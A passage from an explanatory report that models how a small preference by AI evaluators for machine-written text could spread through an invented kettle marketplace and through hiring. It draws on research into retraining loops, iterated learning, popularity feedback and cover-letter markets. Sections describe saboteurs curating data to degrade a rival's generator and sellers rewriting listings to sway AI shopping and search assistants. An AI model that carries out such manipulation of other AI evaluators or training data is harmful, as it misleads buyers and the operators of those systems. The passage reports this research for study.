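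A second run, more relevant to unintended selection, used the classifier's confidence in its answer as the reward, whatever the answer was. Nobody chose a class to favour, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

### When part of the supply is fresh

Not every new listing imitates a winner. Some sellers have never looked at the best-sellers, and others ignore them. Suppose that a fraction a of each round's supply imitates winners, which is the carry-over, and the rest is a fresh draw that is always 10% machine-written. Then

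p′ = (1 − a) × 0.10 + a × [p + s × p(1 − p)].

If half the supply is fresh, the machine-written share after the first round is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.109, or 10.45%. Fresh listings cancel half of the accumulated gain in every round. For b = 0.55, the share settles at 11.0%, where the gain from selection equals the loss to fresh listings, so machine-written listings never take over.

The table shows where the share settles for other values.

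| Carry-over | b = 0.55 | b = 0.65 | b = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| 80% | 15% | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 28% | 68% | 83% |
| 95% | 57% | 85% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The jump from 28% to 57% in the first column comes from a threshold. While machine-written listings are rare, almost every one faces a human-written rival and wins with probability b. The next supply has two places for each winner, so if a share a of sellers imitate, each machine-written listing leaves an average of 2ab imitations. When that average is above 1, machine-written listings multiply even without the fresh draw. When it is below 1, they would die out without the fresh draw, and the bias only adds somewhat to what the draw supplies. The threshold is a = 1/(2b), which is 91% for b = 0.55, 77% for b = 0.65 and 64% for b = 0.78.

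A slight preference therefore produces a large shift only when copying is very faithful. A forecast of the marketplace depends more on whether carry-over is 80% or 95% than on whether b is 0.55 or 0.60, but researchers have measured carry-over much less often than preference.

Unchanged listings have a different effect from fresh ones. Suppose that each week half of the sellers imitate a winner and the other half leave their listings alone. The unchanged listings keep the machine-written share the market had already reached, so nothing pulls it back toward 10%. The formula becomes p′ = p + 0.5 × s × p(1 − p), which halves the speed, and machine-written listings pass 50% in round 45 instead of round 23. A measured carry-over of 50% could therefore mean a long delay if the other half of the supply is unchanged listings, or a permanent ceiling of 11% if it is fresh ones.

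In the retraining loop, original data serves the same purpose as fresh listings. Ferbach and colleagues mixed a fixed reference, such as the original photographs, into every training set. The average reward still ends up higher than it started, but if carry-over is below 1/K, the generator can move only a limited distance from the reference. They repeated the confidence experiment with two-thirds original photographs and one-third chosen outputs. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

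Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that in the same range, where carry-over is below 1/K, the loop approaches a single steady state from any starting point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. When curators choose among four options, this guarantee applies only if more than three-quarters of the training data comes from the reference.

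With two options, the theorem guarantees convergence only when carry-over is below 50%. The half-fresh marketplace has carry-over of exactly 50%, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Whether every such loop converges at or above 50% is an open question, but we can check this marketplace directly because it has only two kinds of listing. The update formula has one steady state between 0 and 1, and the share moves steadily toward it from either side.

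### Curators who disagree or cheat

Zhao and colleagues also allowed curators to differ from one another. They describe the earlier model's curator as always picking the best candidate, but its K-option rule already gives weaker candidates a chance. They add variation in an output's reward, because raters have different tastes or change their minds.

If this variation is the same for all outputs, the loop still ends with those that have the highest underlying reward. If some outputs divide opinion more than others and there are many options, the loop selects for the highest average of e^r, which favours outputs that a few raters love. Suppose listing A always has a reward of 0.3, while listing B has a reward of 1.5 on a fifth of viewings and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.3, but the average of e^r is 1.35 for A and 1.70 for B, so B takes over. This effect does not arise in the two-option marketplace,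 because the share formula is linear in b. If half of the decisions have a b of 0.65 and half have 0.45, the result is the same as if all had 0.55.

Without fresh data, the end point is very sensitive to small changes in reward. An evaluator with b = 0.501 eventually fills the marketplace with machine-written listings, while one with b = 0.499 eventually removes them. At b = 0.501, machine-written listings would take about 1,100 rounds to reach 50%, which is more than twenty years of weekly rewriting, so a proof about the end point is a poor guide to what happens within any period that matters. Fresh data removes this sensitivity. When evaluators see two options and three-quarters of the supply is fresh, the bound from Zhao and colleagues implies that moving b from 0.50 to 0.55 can change the machine-written share by at most 2.5 percentage points. In the marketplace, the actual change is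 0.3 points.

Curators may also be trying to do harm. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to choose badly on a rival's platform. The average reward for users still rises if the saboteurs' rewards are positively correlated with those of ordinary users, but it may fall if the correlation is negative. In the marketplace, again, only the average choice matters, so saboteurs who always chose the human-written listing would cancel a b of 0.55 if they made one in eleven of the decisions.

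In their CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users ranked the classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first. Reversing a carefully chosen 20% of the users' pairwise preferences made the generator produce mostly images from the least popular classes. Reversing a random 20% did much less damage, though the results varied a lot from run to run. Adding original photographs moved the generator back toward the original mix of classes, but not toward what users wanted. This fits the share formula, in which fresh supply pulls the share back to its starting value whether the bias that moved it was good or bad.

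Two extensions from 2026 relax other assumptions. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) models two generators that train on each other's output as well as their own. Enough real data still brings the pair to a stable point, but using more human-chosen data for one generator can leave it less aligned with its users, which never happens when a generator trains alone. A forecast for one platform could therefore be wrong if its sellers also copy from another. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift toward what the generator shows them. Again, an early leader can take over without outside data, while enough outside data leads to a single stable mix.

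### More decisions or more rounds

AI evaluators may make millions of choices a day, but as with the police stops, more contests in a single round make the effect of a bias more predictable, not larger. With 100 contests, the winners' share has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the bias could easily go unnoticed or appear to point the other way. With a million, the standard error is 0.03 points.

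If the marketplace instead spread the same million contests over 23 rounds of about 43,000, with full carry-over, machine-written listings would be in the majority at the end, because sellers rewrite their listings between rounds. How long this takes depends on how the copying happens. Sellers who watch their sales can complete a round in a week. If copying happened only through the training of new models, and developers retrained twice a year on whatever had won, 23 rounds would take more than eleven years.

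When there are few contests, chance can overwhelm the bias. Biologists call random change in a population's make-up *drift*. *Neutral evolution* (2011) proposes drift as a null model for language, the pattern to expect when no variant has an advantage. The usual rule in population genetics is that selection outweighs drift when s, the strength of selection, is well above 1/N, where N is the number of individuals that leave descendants independently. In the marketplace, N is the number of winners that sellers copy.

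With full carry-over, chance eventually removes one of the two kinds even if the evaluator is neutral, and machine-written listings survive with a probability equal to their starting share. A standard approximation for the probability that they take over when s is above zero is

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

| Winners copied per round (N) | b = 0.50 | b = 0.51 | b = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12% | 21% |
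| 100 | 10% | 34% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 98% | Over 99% |

For b = 0.55, 1/N equals s when N is 10, and human-written listings still win out about four times in five. A marketplace with 10,000 listings would have an N of 10, however many contests it held, if a popular guide for sellers reprinted ten of the week's winners and everyone copied from the guide.

Drift also limits what observers can learn from a small market. With 100 winners, chance moves the share by about 3 points in a typical round, while the bias adds 0.9 points. The effect of bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. The two are therefore equal after about eleven rounds, and a rising share before then is only weak evidence of bias.

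The calculation assumes that errors in different contests are independent, which may not hold if one model makes all the decisions. A model that overrates the phrase "perfect for any kitchen" will do so in every contest, so the error won't average out, even over a million decisions. Because the listings that benefit may be human-written or machine-written, such quirks behave more like drift than a steady preference. They also make the effective N smaller than the number of decisions.

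### Bias in copying

The share can also change because imitators alter what they copy. Linguists have studied this as *iterated learning*, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, model a chain of learners. Each hears some sentences from the previous learner and combines them with a *prior*, which represents how easily the learner would come to adopt each possible language before hearing anything. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each language:

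P(language | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | language) × P(language).

The learner adopts a language and produces sentences for the next learner. No one chooses between competing speakers, so there is no selection in the sense of the share formula.

The result depends on how learners use those probabilities. If each learner picks a language at random in proportion to its probability, the chain converges to the prior, so a weak bias stays weak. A language with a prior of 60% ends up with 60% of learners, whatever language the first learner spoke and however many sentences each learner heard. This happens because the prior influences every learner, while the first learner's language influences only the next few.

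If learners always adopt the most probable language, a weak bias can become very strong. *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a 2006 conference paper by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives a small example with four meanings and four word classes, which allow 256 possible languages. In a completely regular language, all four meanings belong to the same class, and in a completely irregular one, each has its own. The prior makes each completely regular language only 1.7 times as probable as each completely irregular one, and the four completely regular languages together have a prior probability of 2.3%. After many generations, their share is 58% if each learner hears ten examples and 84% if each hears only three.

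Small biases are amplified because a few examples often fit several languages equally well. A learner who always picks the most probable language will then follow the prior every time, even if the prior favors one language only slightly. Dowman and colleagues found that the final mix of languages depended on how the prior ranked them, and that the strength of the bias often made no difference. The journal version, *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), adds that cultural transmission can produce what look like adaptations even without natural selection.

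Neither rule describes real populations exactly. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews evidence that the results change when people learn in groups instead of single-file chains, and that learners with stronger biases can disproportionately influence mixed chains. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) combined a model with an experiment on adults learning an artificial language. They found that weak biases sometimes had strong effects on the structure of the languages, while strong biases sometimes had little or no effect.

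Language models can form such chains too. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, which they used to train a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text carried changes forward. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. With no filtering, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

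They also ran versions that kept only 70% of the passages each time. Having a larger model choose passages that conveyed information well prevented the later decline, but keeping a random 70% did not. An AI evaluator can therefore counteract a bias in copying. The evaluator's choices had this effect, since the random filter discarded just as much text. All text after the first generation was machine-made, so the experiment does not measure the balance between human and machine work.

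In the marketplace, a bias in copying would mean that when sellers imitate human-written winners, some of the copies are machine-written. Suppose 2% of the copies of human-written listings are machine-written, while 1% of the copies of machine-written listings are human-written. For two variants, the formula from Griffiths and Kalish gives a long-run machine-written share of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or two-thirds. Even with a neutral evaluator, machine-written listings pass 50% in round 41.

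If the evaluator also has a b of 0.55, they pass 50% in round 14, compared with round 23 from the evaluator's preference alone. Someone who attributed the whole rise to the evaluator would estimate b at about 0.585. Including a neutral condition, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their experiment, guards against this mistake.

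## How popularity and producers' responses change the outcome

The calculations so far assume that the preference rate is constant and that earlier contests don't affect later ones. But real shops display how well each listing has sold, tastes change, and sellers who expect an AI evaluator write for it.

### The Music Lab experiments

The best-known evidence on popularity comes from the Music Lab, an online music market. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, who could listen to, rate and download them. They ran two experiments with about 7,200 people each. In both, a random fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people and also saw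 how often earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. The first experiment listed the songs in random order, and the second ranked them by downloads for people in the worlds.

The participants who saw no counts provide a measure of each song's appeal. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in this independent group, and ranking the songs by downloads increased the inequality. A song's success also varied from world to world, although every world had the same songs and similar listeners and started with no downloads. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

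In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the most appealing songs eventually regained their popularity.

### Whether popularity magnifies a small bias or buries it

The Music Lab didn't test a bias toward one kind of song, but a simple model can show what popularity would do to one. Suppose a listing's chance of making the next sale is proportional to

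appeal × (past sales)^α,

where α is the strength of the popularity feedback. With b at 0.55, a machine-written listing has 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, times the appeal of an equal human-written one. Each listing's share of past sales settles when it matches its share of new sales. If α is below 1, that happens when

share ∝ appeal^(1/(1 − α)).

An α of 0.5 therefore squares the advantage, turning 1.22 into 1.49.

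*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* has data for a rough estimate of α for AI buyers. The researchers randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts, badges and positions in 500 scenarios for each kind of product. They fitted a model in which a product's chance of selection is proportional to its number of reviews raised to a power. That power was 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. If reviews accumulate in proportion to sales, these powers are estimates of α.

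The table shows the long-run result in the invented marketplace if every seller offers the same kettle and all listings start together.

| Popularity feedback (α) | Machine-written share of sales |
|---|---|
| 0 (buyers see no counts) | 12% |
| 0.42 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 14% |
| 0.50 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 14% |
| 0.74 (GPT-4.1) | 19% |
| 1 | 100% |

Popularity therefore magnifies the average effect of the bias, but the larger effects appear slowly. With α at 0.74, machine-written listings account for only about 16% of sales when a typical human-written listing has 100 sales. With α at 1, they reach half of all sales only when a typical human-written listing has about 20,000.

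Popularity feedback makes the outcome for any single listing harder to predict, because it compounds luck in the first few sales along with the bias. Without feedback, a machine-written listing would lead by 22% on average and be ahead of a given human-written rival about 93% of the time once human-written listings averaged 100 sales. With α at 1, its average lead at that point is nearly 180%, but it is ahead only about 75% of the time.

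So popularity can make the bias harder to see in one listing's sales, where luck matters more, while increasing its effect on the sales of machine-written listings as a group. The marketplace has 1,000 of these listings, and their good and bad luck mostly cancels out. If α is above 1, it no longer cancels out, because a single listing ends up with nearly all later sales. The machine-written share of sales then ends up near 100% or near zero, depending on whether a machine wrote that listing.

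The feedback may be stronger than the review counts suggest. Shops often give best-sellers better positions and badges, and AI buyers respond to both. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) also argue on theoretical grounds that recommenders built on transformers, the architecture behind language models, can give popular items more exposure than their popularity justifies. This corresponds to an α above 1 in the formula.

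Popularity can also delay the shift, because established listings already have more reviews. By the same estimates, an older human-written listing needs only 31% to 62% more reviews than a new machine-written rival to cancel a b of 0.55. If most best-sellers date from before sellers used AI, popularity will protect human-written listings at first.

### Herding among AI evaluators

AI evaluators may follow the crowd more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each model played thousands of listeners with different ages, backgrounds and musical tastes. Each of these agents saw all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The independent group had 1,440 agents, and each world with visible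 counts had 720.

When titles appeared in random order, the models' choices moved on average about nine times as far from the independent group's choices as people's did, by a standard measure. When the most recommended songs came first, they moved about four times as far. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in these ranked lists predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal did.

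People corrected early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With ranked lists, the average change in this match was close to zero for the models.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when lists were ranked. The comparison with people is approximate, because the models read lyrics and recommended songs, while the original participants listened to songs and downloaded them. Hashemi and colleagues also tested each model only in a population of its own copies. Still, their results suggest that early luck would matter more in a shop where one AI model does most of the buying.

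### Popularity changes what people make

The Music Lab had a fixed set of songs, so it couldn't show how popularity affects new work. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 people selected and modified black-and-white images of 256 pixels. Each of 128 separate markets began with one image and ran for 60 generations. In each generation, one participant saw up to 12 recent images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels and added the result to the market. Participants aimed to make images that later participants would choose. In half of the markets, they could see how often earlier participants had chosen each image.

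Showing popularity counts made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete inequality, was 0.69 with the counts and 0.61 without them. Images within a market also became more alike, and new kinds of image appeared more slowly. For most of the experiment, raters found images from markets with counts less attractive and less creative. The difference shrank or reversed near the end, but the data were too noisy to confirm a reversal.

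People who saw the counts also edited more cautiously. The odds that they turned an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and the odds that they extended a pattern already in it were 18% higher. If visible sales figures likewise make sellers copy best-sellers more closely, they could raise carry-over. With b at 0.55, carry-over has to be above 91% before machine-written listings multiply on their own. Gautheron and colleagues didn't measure carry-over, though, because everyone in both conditions had to build on an existing image.

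### When tastes follow the supply

People may come to like whatever they see most often. The model by Wei and colleagues adds this to the loop in which developers retrain a generator on outputs that users chose. It represents each work, and the user's taste, as a list of numbers describing features such as tone or topic. The better a work's features match the user's taste, the more likely the user is to choose it. After each round, taste moves a little toward the current supply:

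new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the supply.

Here β is the speed at which tastes change. If the generator trains only on chosen outputs, every kind of work has a self-reinforcing equilibrium in which that kind makes up the entire supply and users want nothing else.

The theorem about reaching such an equilibrium applies only if one kind of work is already close to dominating. If human-written and machine-written listings have unrelated features, that kind must make up at least 87.5% of the supply, and more if users see few options at a time. Users' tastes must also be close to that kind. Machine-written listings, at 10% of the supply, are far below this threshold, while human-written listings, at 90%, may be above it.

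An experiment with the same small photographs that Ferbach and colleagues used shows that a kind of work can still take over from a smaller starting share. When the simulated users began with a taste for aeroplanes alone, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the generator's images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users began with a taste for cats, cats took over. But the preference for aeroplanes was far stronger than the preference in the marketplace, because these users would have picked a clear picture of an aeroplane over one of a cat about 99% of the time.

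With a small bias, changing tastes can stop the shift. Suppose shoppers in the marketplace start with a b of 0.55, every seller copies a winner, and tastes move 1% of the way toward the supply each round, the rate in the main photograph experiment. In a simple two-option version of the model, the machine-written share climbs to about 30% by round 33 and then falls, because shoppers have seen mostly human-written listings and gradually come to prefer them. If tastes move only 0.1% of the way each round, machine-written listings pass 50% in round 24, and soon afterwards the changing tastes start to favour them. Tastes that change quickly can therefore shift toward whatever is already common before a small bias has time to build a majority.

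Outside data can prevent either kind of takeover. When 90% of each training set consisted of original photographs, all ten classes of image stayed roughly equal, whichever class users preferred at first. The proof that outside data leads to a single outcome requires more than 99.7% outside data, even when taste has only a moderate influence on choices. The experiment suggests that much less is enough in practice.

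An AI evaluator's preferences can change when its model is updated. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, replacing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release substantially changed which products sold, partly because the model's preference shifted from the bottom row of the page to the top row. A seller who had adapted a listing to the old model could have lost sales after the update without changing the listing again. But the listing would keep its existing reviews, so the old model's preferences could still influence the new model's choices through popularity.

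### Sellers who write for an AI buyer

Sellers can respond to an AI evaluator much faster than tastes change. In the same study, an AI assistant rewrote one seller's product description to appeal to an AI buyer. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The page listed eight products, so an equal share would have been 12.5%.

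The results behind these averages were very uneven. Across eight kinds of product and three buyers, a rewrite made a statistically significant difference in only a quarter of the combinations. Those gains ranged from 9 points to nearly 24, with the largest for a phone case.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found even smaller benefits from rewriting. They tested nine ways of rewriting or adding to web pages so that an AI search assistant would mention them earlier, on six kinds of content, from shop products to news. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, only three of the 54 combinations of method and content produced a significant improvement, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best method moved a shop product up by an average of 0.36 places. Putting the product first in the material the assistant read moved it up by 2.77 places.

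The results may differ from the shopping study's partly because that study rewrote the description to suit the buyer, while the search experiment used general rewriting methods, such as adding statistics or a more authoritative tone. In both studies, the competing items differed in more than their wording, which weakens any preference about style.

Only one seller rewrote in the shopping study. Puerto and colleagues also varied how many competitors used the same method, from one of ten to all ten. The average gain shrank as more of them adopted it and approached zero when all ten had, because ten products can't all move up the same list.

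A similar calculation for the marketplace shows why sellers would keep using AI after most of its benefit has gone. A machine-written listing has an advantage only when it is compared with a human-written one, so its chance of beating a random rival is 0.55 − 0.05p, where p is the machine-written share. A human-written listing's chance is 0.50 − 0.05p, which is always 0.05 lower.

| Machine-written share | Machine-written listing wins | Human-written listing wins |
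|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| Nearly 100% | 50% | 45% |

Sellers who adopt machine-written listings early gain an advantage, but it disappears as others follow. Sellers who hold out do worse and worse, and at every stage each of them would gain 5 percentage points by switching. When everyone has switched, they are all back at 50%, but every listing is now machine-written.

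Sellers can switch to machine-written listings before they have evidence that switching works. If 5% of those who still write their own listings switch each week because they have heard that AI buyers prefer machine prose, machine-written listings pass 50% in week 12, even if the evaluator is neutral. With b at 0.55 and sellers who copy winners, selection alone would take 23 rounds to pass 50%.

### What happened to job applications

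Online labour markets show what happens when many people adopt AI writing. In an early experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some got algorithmic help with their résumés. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, found that the help made people 8% more likely to get a job and found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with them. The tool did not generate text, and its users had an advantage over people without it.

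Generative AI changed what employers could learn from a good cover letter. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs. The site introduced an AI cover-letter writer for some members in April 2023. Nearly two-thirds of eligible workers tried it, and it helped write about 17% of the letters in the sample. Using it made a letter's wording match the job post much more closely, by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to the tool also seemed to increase a worker's chance of hearing back by 5.2%, but that result did not hold in every check.

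After the tool launched, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not account for the whole change.

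If everyone's text is polished, evaluators have more reason to look at past success, which favours established workers and sellers and reduces the influence of any preference about style. Cui and colleagues found that this shift was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site, perhaps because they knew the applicants better. An AI evaluator whose training ended before polished text became common would not adjust unless someone updated it or changed its instructions.

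Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate how this could affect who gets hired. Before language models were common, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and more able workers found it easier, so a tailored letter was a sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carried no information, and found that employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

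That simulation is closer to a worst case than a measurement, because letters on the site kept about half their correlation with replies. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in the total number of hires after the launch, but different people could still have got the jobs. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, the effect was more moderate: generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4% to 9%.

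*Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without increasing interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

AI has had a similar effect on employers' job posts. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) randomly offered some employers an AI-written first draft. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of hires didn't rise. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that about 75% of the employers offered the AI used it, and most of those accepted its draft without edits. The posts became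 more generic, and some came from employers with little intention of hiring. Wiles and Horton estimate that, per post, jobseekers lost six times as much in wasted time as employers saved.

### Replacement and adoption

The machine-made share can rise in two ways. In *replacement*, people stop producing and AI systems or their operators take their place. In *adoption*, the same people keep producing but use a model to write or rewrite their work.

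Suppose the marketplace has 100 sellers with one listing each. Ten are companies that generate their listings automatically, and 90 are people who write their own. If half the people leave and automated companies take their places, the machine-written share rises from 10% to 55%. If all 90 people stay and half of them start using a chatbot to write their listings, the share also rises to 55%. The two outcomes look the same in a count of machine-written listings, but in the first, 45 people have lost their business.

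The evidence from labour markets is mostly about people adopting AI rather than being replaced by it. On Freelancer.com, people were still the ones seeking work, and most of those who used the AI tool submitted its letters with little or no editing. Similarly, a shopkeeper who uses AI to write a product description still sells the same product. Replacement is more likely where the text itself is the product, as with articles and novels, because a buyer who chooses a machine-written novel does not need a human novelist.

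Adopting a chatbot may be easier to reverse than leaving the market. If a platform starts to penalise machine-written listings, sellers who use a chatbot can go back to writing their own, while those who have already left may not return. But chatbot users may lose practice at writing, and the older listings they could have imitated may no longer be on the site.

People who adopt AI tools still make some decisions themselves. On Freelancer.com, workers who had written better cover letters before the AI writing tool arrived spent more time editing its drafts. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. This doesn't prove that editing caused the offers, because workers may spend longer on applications for jobs that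 suit them.

People can also adopt the machine style without using a model, by imitating best-selling listings. The overall style then changes even though the share of work written by models stays the same. A forecast should therefore track three things separately: how many people still produce work, how much of the work models wrote, and how closely all of it resembles machine prose.

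## How many decisions AI makes and what pulls the other way

The estimate so far treats every buyer in the invented marketplace as an AI evaluator. In a real shop, AI agents make some of the purchases and people make the rest, and the people may have different tastes. Let c be the *coverage*, the fraction of decisions that AI evaluators make or effectively settle, and let h be the rate at which people pick the machine-made version from an otherwise equal pair. The selection coefficient is then a weighted average of the two groups' leanings:

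s = c(2b − 1) + (1 − c)(2h − 1).

If people are neutral and AI makes half the decisions, s in the marketplace falls from 0.10 to 0.05. With full carry-over, machine-written listings pass 50% in round 45 instead of round 23. The minimum carry-over at which these listings can multiply on their own rises from 91% to 95%.

### The break-even coverage

If people lean against machine-made work and AI evaluators lean toward it, the two cancel out at some level of coverage. Setting s to zero gives

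c = (0.5 − h) / (b − h).

In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, individual models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while six research assistants chose them 36% of the time. The break-even coverage is 0.14/0.41, or 34%, for the least biased model and 0.14/0.59, or 24%, for the most biased. Machine-written product descriptions would therefore be chosen more than half the time only once AI made about a quarter to a third of purchasing decisions. Laurito and colleagues don't calculate a break-even point, and this one depends on the judgements of only six people, who could also answer that they had no preference. If a tenth of their answers were "no preference" and the 36% counts those answers in the total, the human rate h is really 0.40, and the break-even coverage for an average model falls from 26% to 20%.

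The table shows the break-even coverage for other combinations.

| People's rate (h) | b = 0.55 | b = 0.65 | b = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 29% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.36 | 74% | 48% | 26% |

If AI evaluators only slightly prefer machine-written text, they have to make a large share of the decisions to overcome even a mild human dislike of it. If b were 0.55 and shoppers felt about machine-written listings as those research assistants did, the marketplace's AI agents would have to make three-quarters of the purchases.

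The human rate varies widely by type of work. The research assistants chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 61% of the time, so abstracts have no break-even point. Machine-written ones gain even if people make every decision, and more AI coverage speeds this up. Health advice may be closer to product copy. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, found that the odds of a higher rating from human raters were 2.65 times as great for answers by people. If this ratio comes from a standard model of ordered ratings, h is about 0.34.

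The weighted average applies when people and AI agents choose from the same listings and sellers copy winners without knowing who chose them. Sellers who can tell the two groups apart might write one version for agents and another for people. The machine-written share would then rise in the listings for one group and fall in those for the other.

### Use and delegation in hiring

Figures for how many companies use AI vary widely, largely because they count different things. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (data.europa.eu) reports official statistics showing that 20% of EU companies used any AI in 2025, and about 12% used it to analyse text. The algorithms in the US estimate need not involve a language model, and a count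 of companies gives a small builder the same weight as a bank with thousands of applicants. Neither figure shows how often the software makes the decision.

Companies that serve jobseekers have surveyed this more directly, but their results conflict. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that in a Resume Genius poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents to another 2026 survey said AI rejected applicants before anyone reviewed them. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) describes that survey as covering 1,000 US human resources employees. A 2024 survey, however, found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants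 without human review. Some of the gap may come from wording, since a company whose software rejects everyone without a work permit can truthfully say that it rejects people automatically, even if no AI judges their writing.

Employers may also misdescribe their own practice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the tools were in practice making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, so the evidence can't show how common this is, but it suggests that surveys of employers understate how much they delegate to AI.

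The best record of actual decisions comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and hiring managers were unlikely to look at those again. The average position had 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all. The data, which run from 2018 to 2022, are evidence about coverage, but they can't be used to estimate b because they involve games, not text.

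The software's influence depends on how many applicants it removes. The pymetrics algorithms passed 58% of applications, and employers then chose more selectively among those. With b at 0.55, a screen that lenient would raise the machine-written share from 10% to 11%, while one that passed only the top 5% would raise it to 14%. If people then chose half of that 5% with an equally strong bias against machine-written applications, the share would still be about 12%. An AI system's bias can therefore outweigh that of the people who make the final choice if the AI is more selective.

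For the first screening of job applications, a coverage (c) of 0.35 is a reasonable middle value, with 0.1 and 0.65 as limits. These values are rough because they come from the share of EU companies that analyse text with AI and from the two US surveys. With c at 0.35 and b at 0.65, people would have to choose the machine-written application less than 42% of the time to cancel the AI's effect.

Some direct evidence suggests that commercial hiring tools share the preference. The campaign group Privacy International sent test applications through two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026). Both platforms scored generic CVs by ChatGPT above human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. But ChatGPT had worked from the wording of the job description, so the platforms may have rewarded matching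 keywords. Identical CVs also received different scores on different attempts, and on Talenteria the gap was large enough to decide whether someone got an interview.

### When a person signs off

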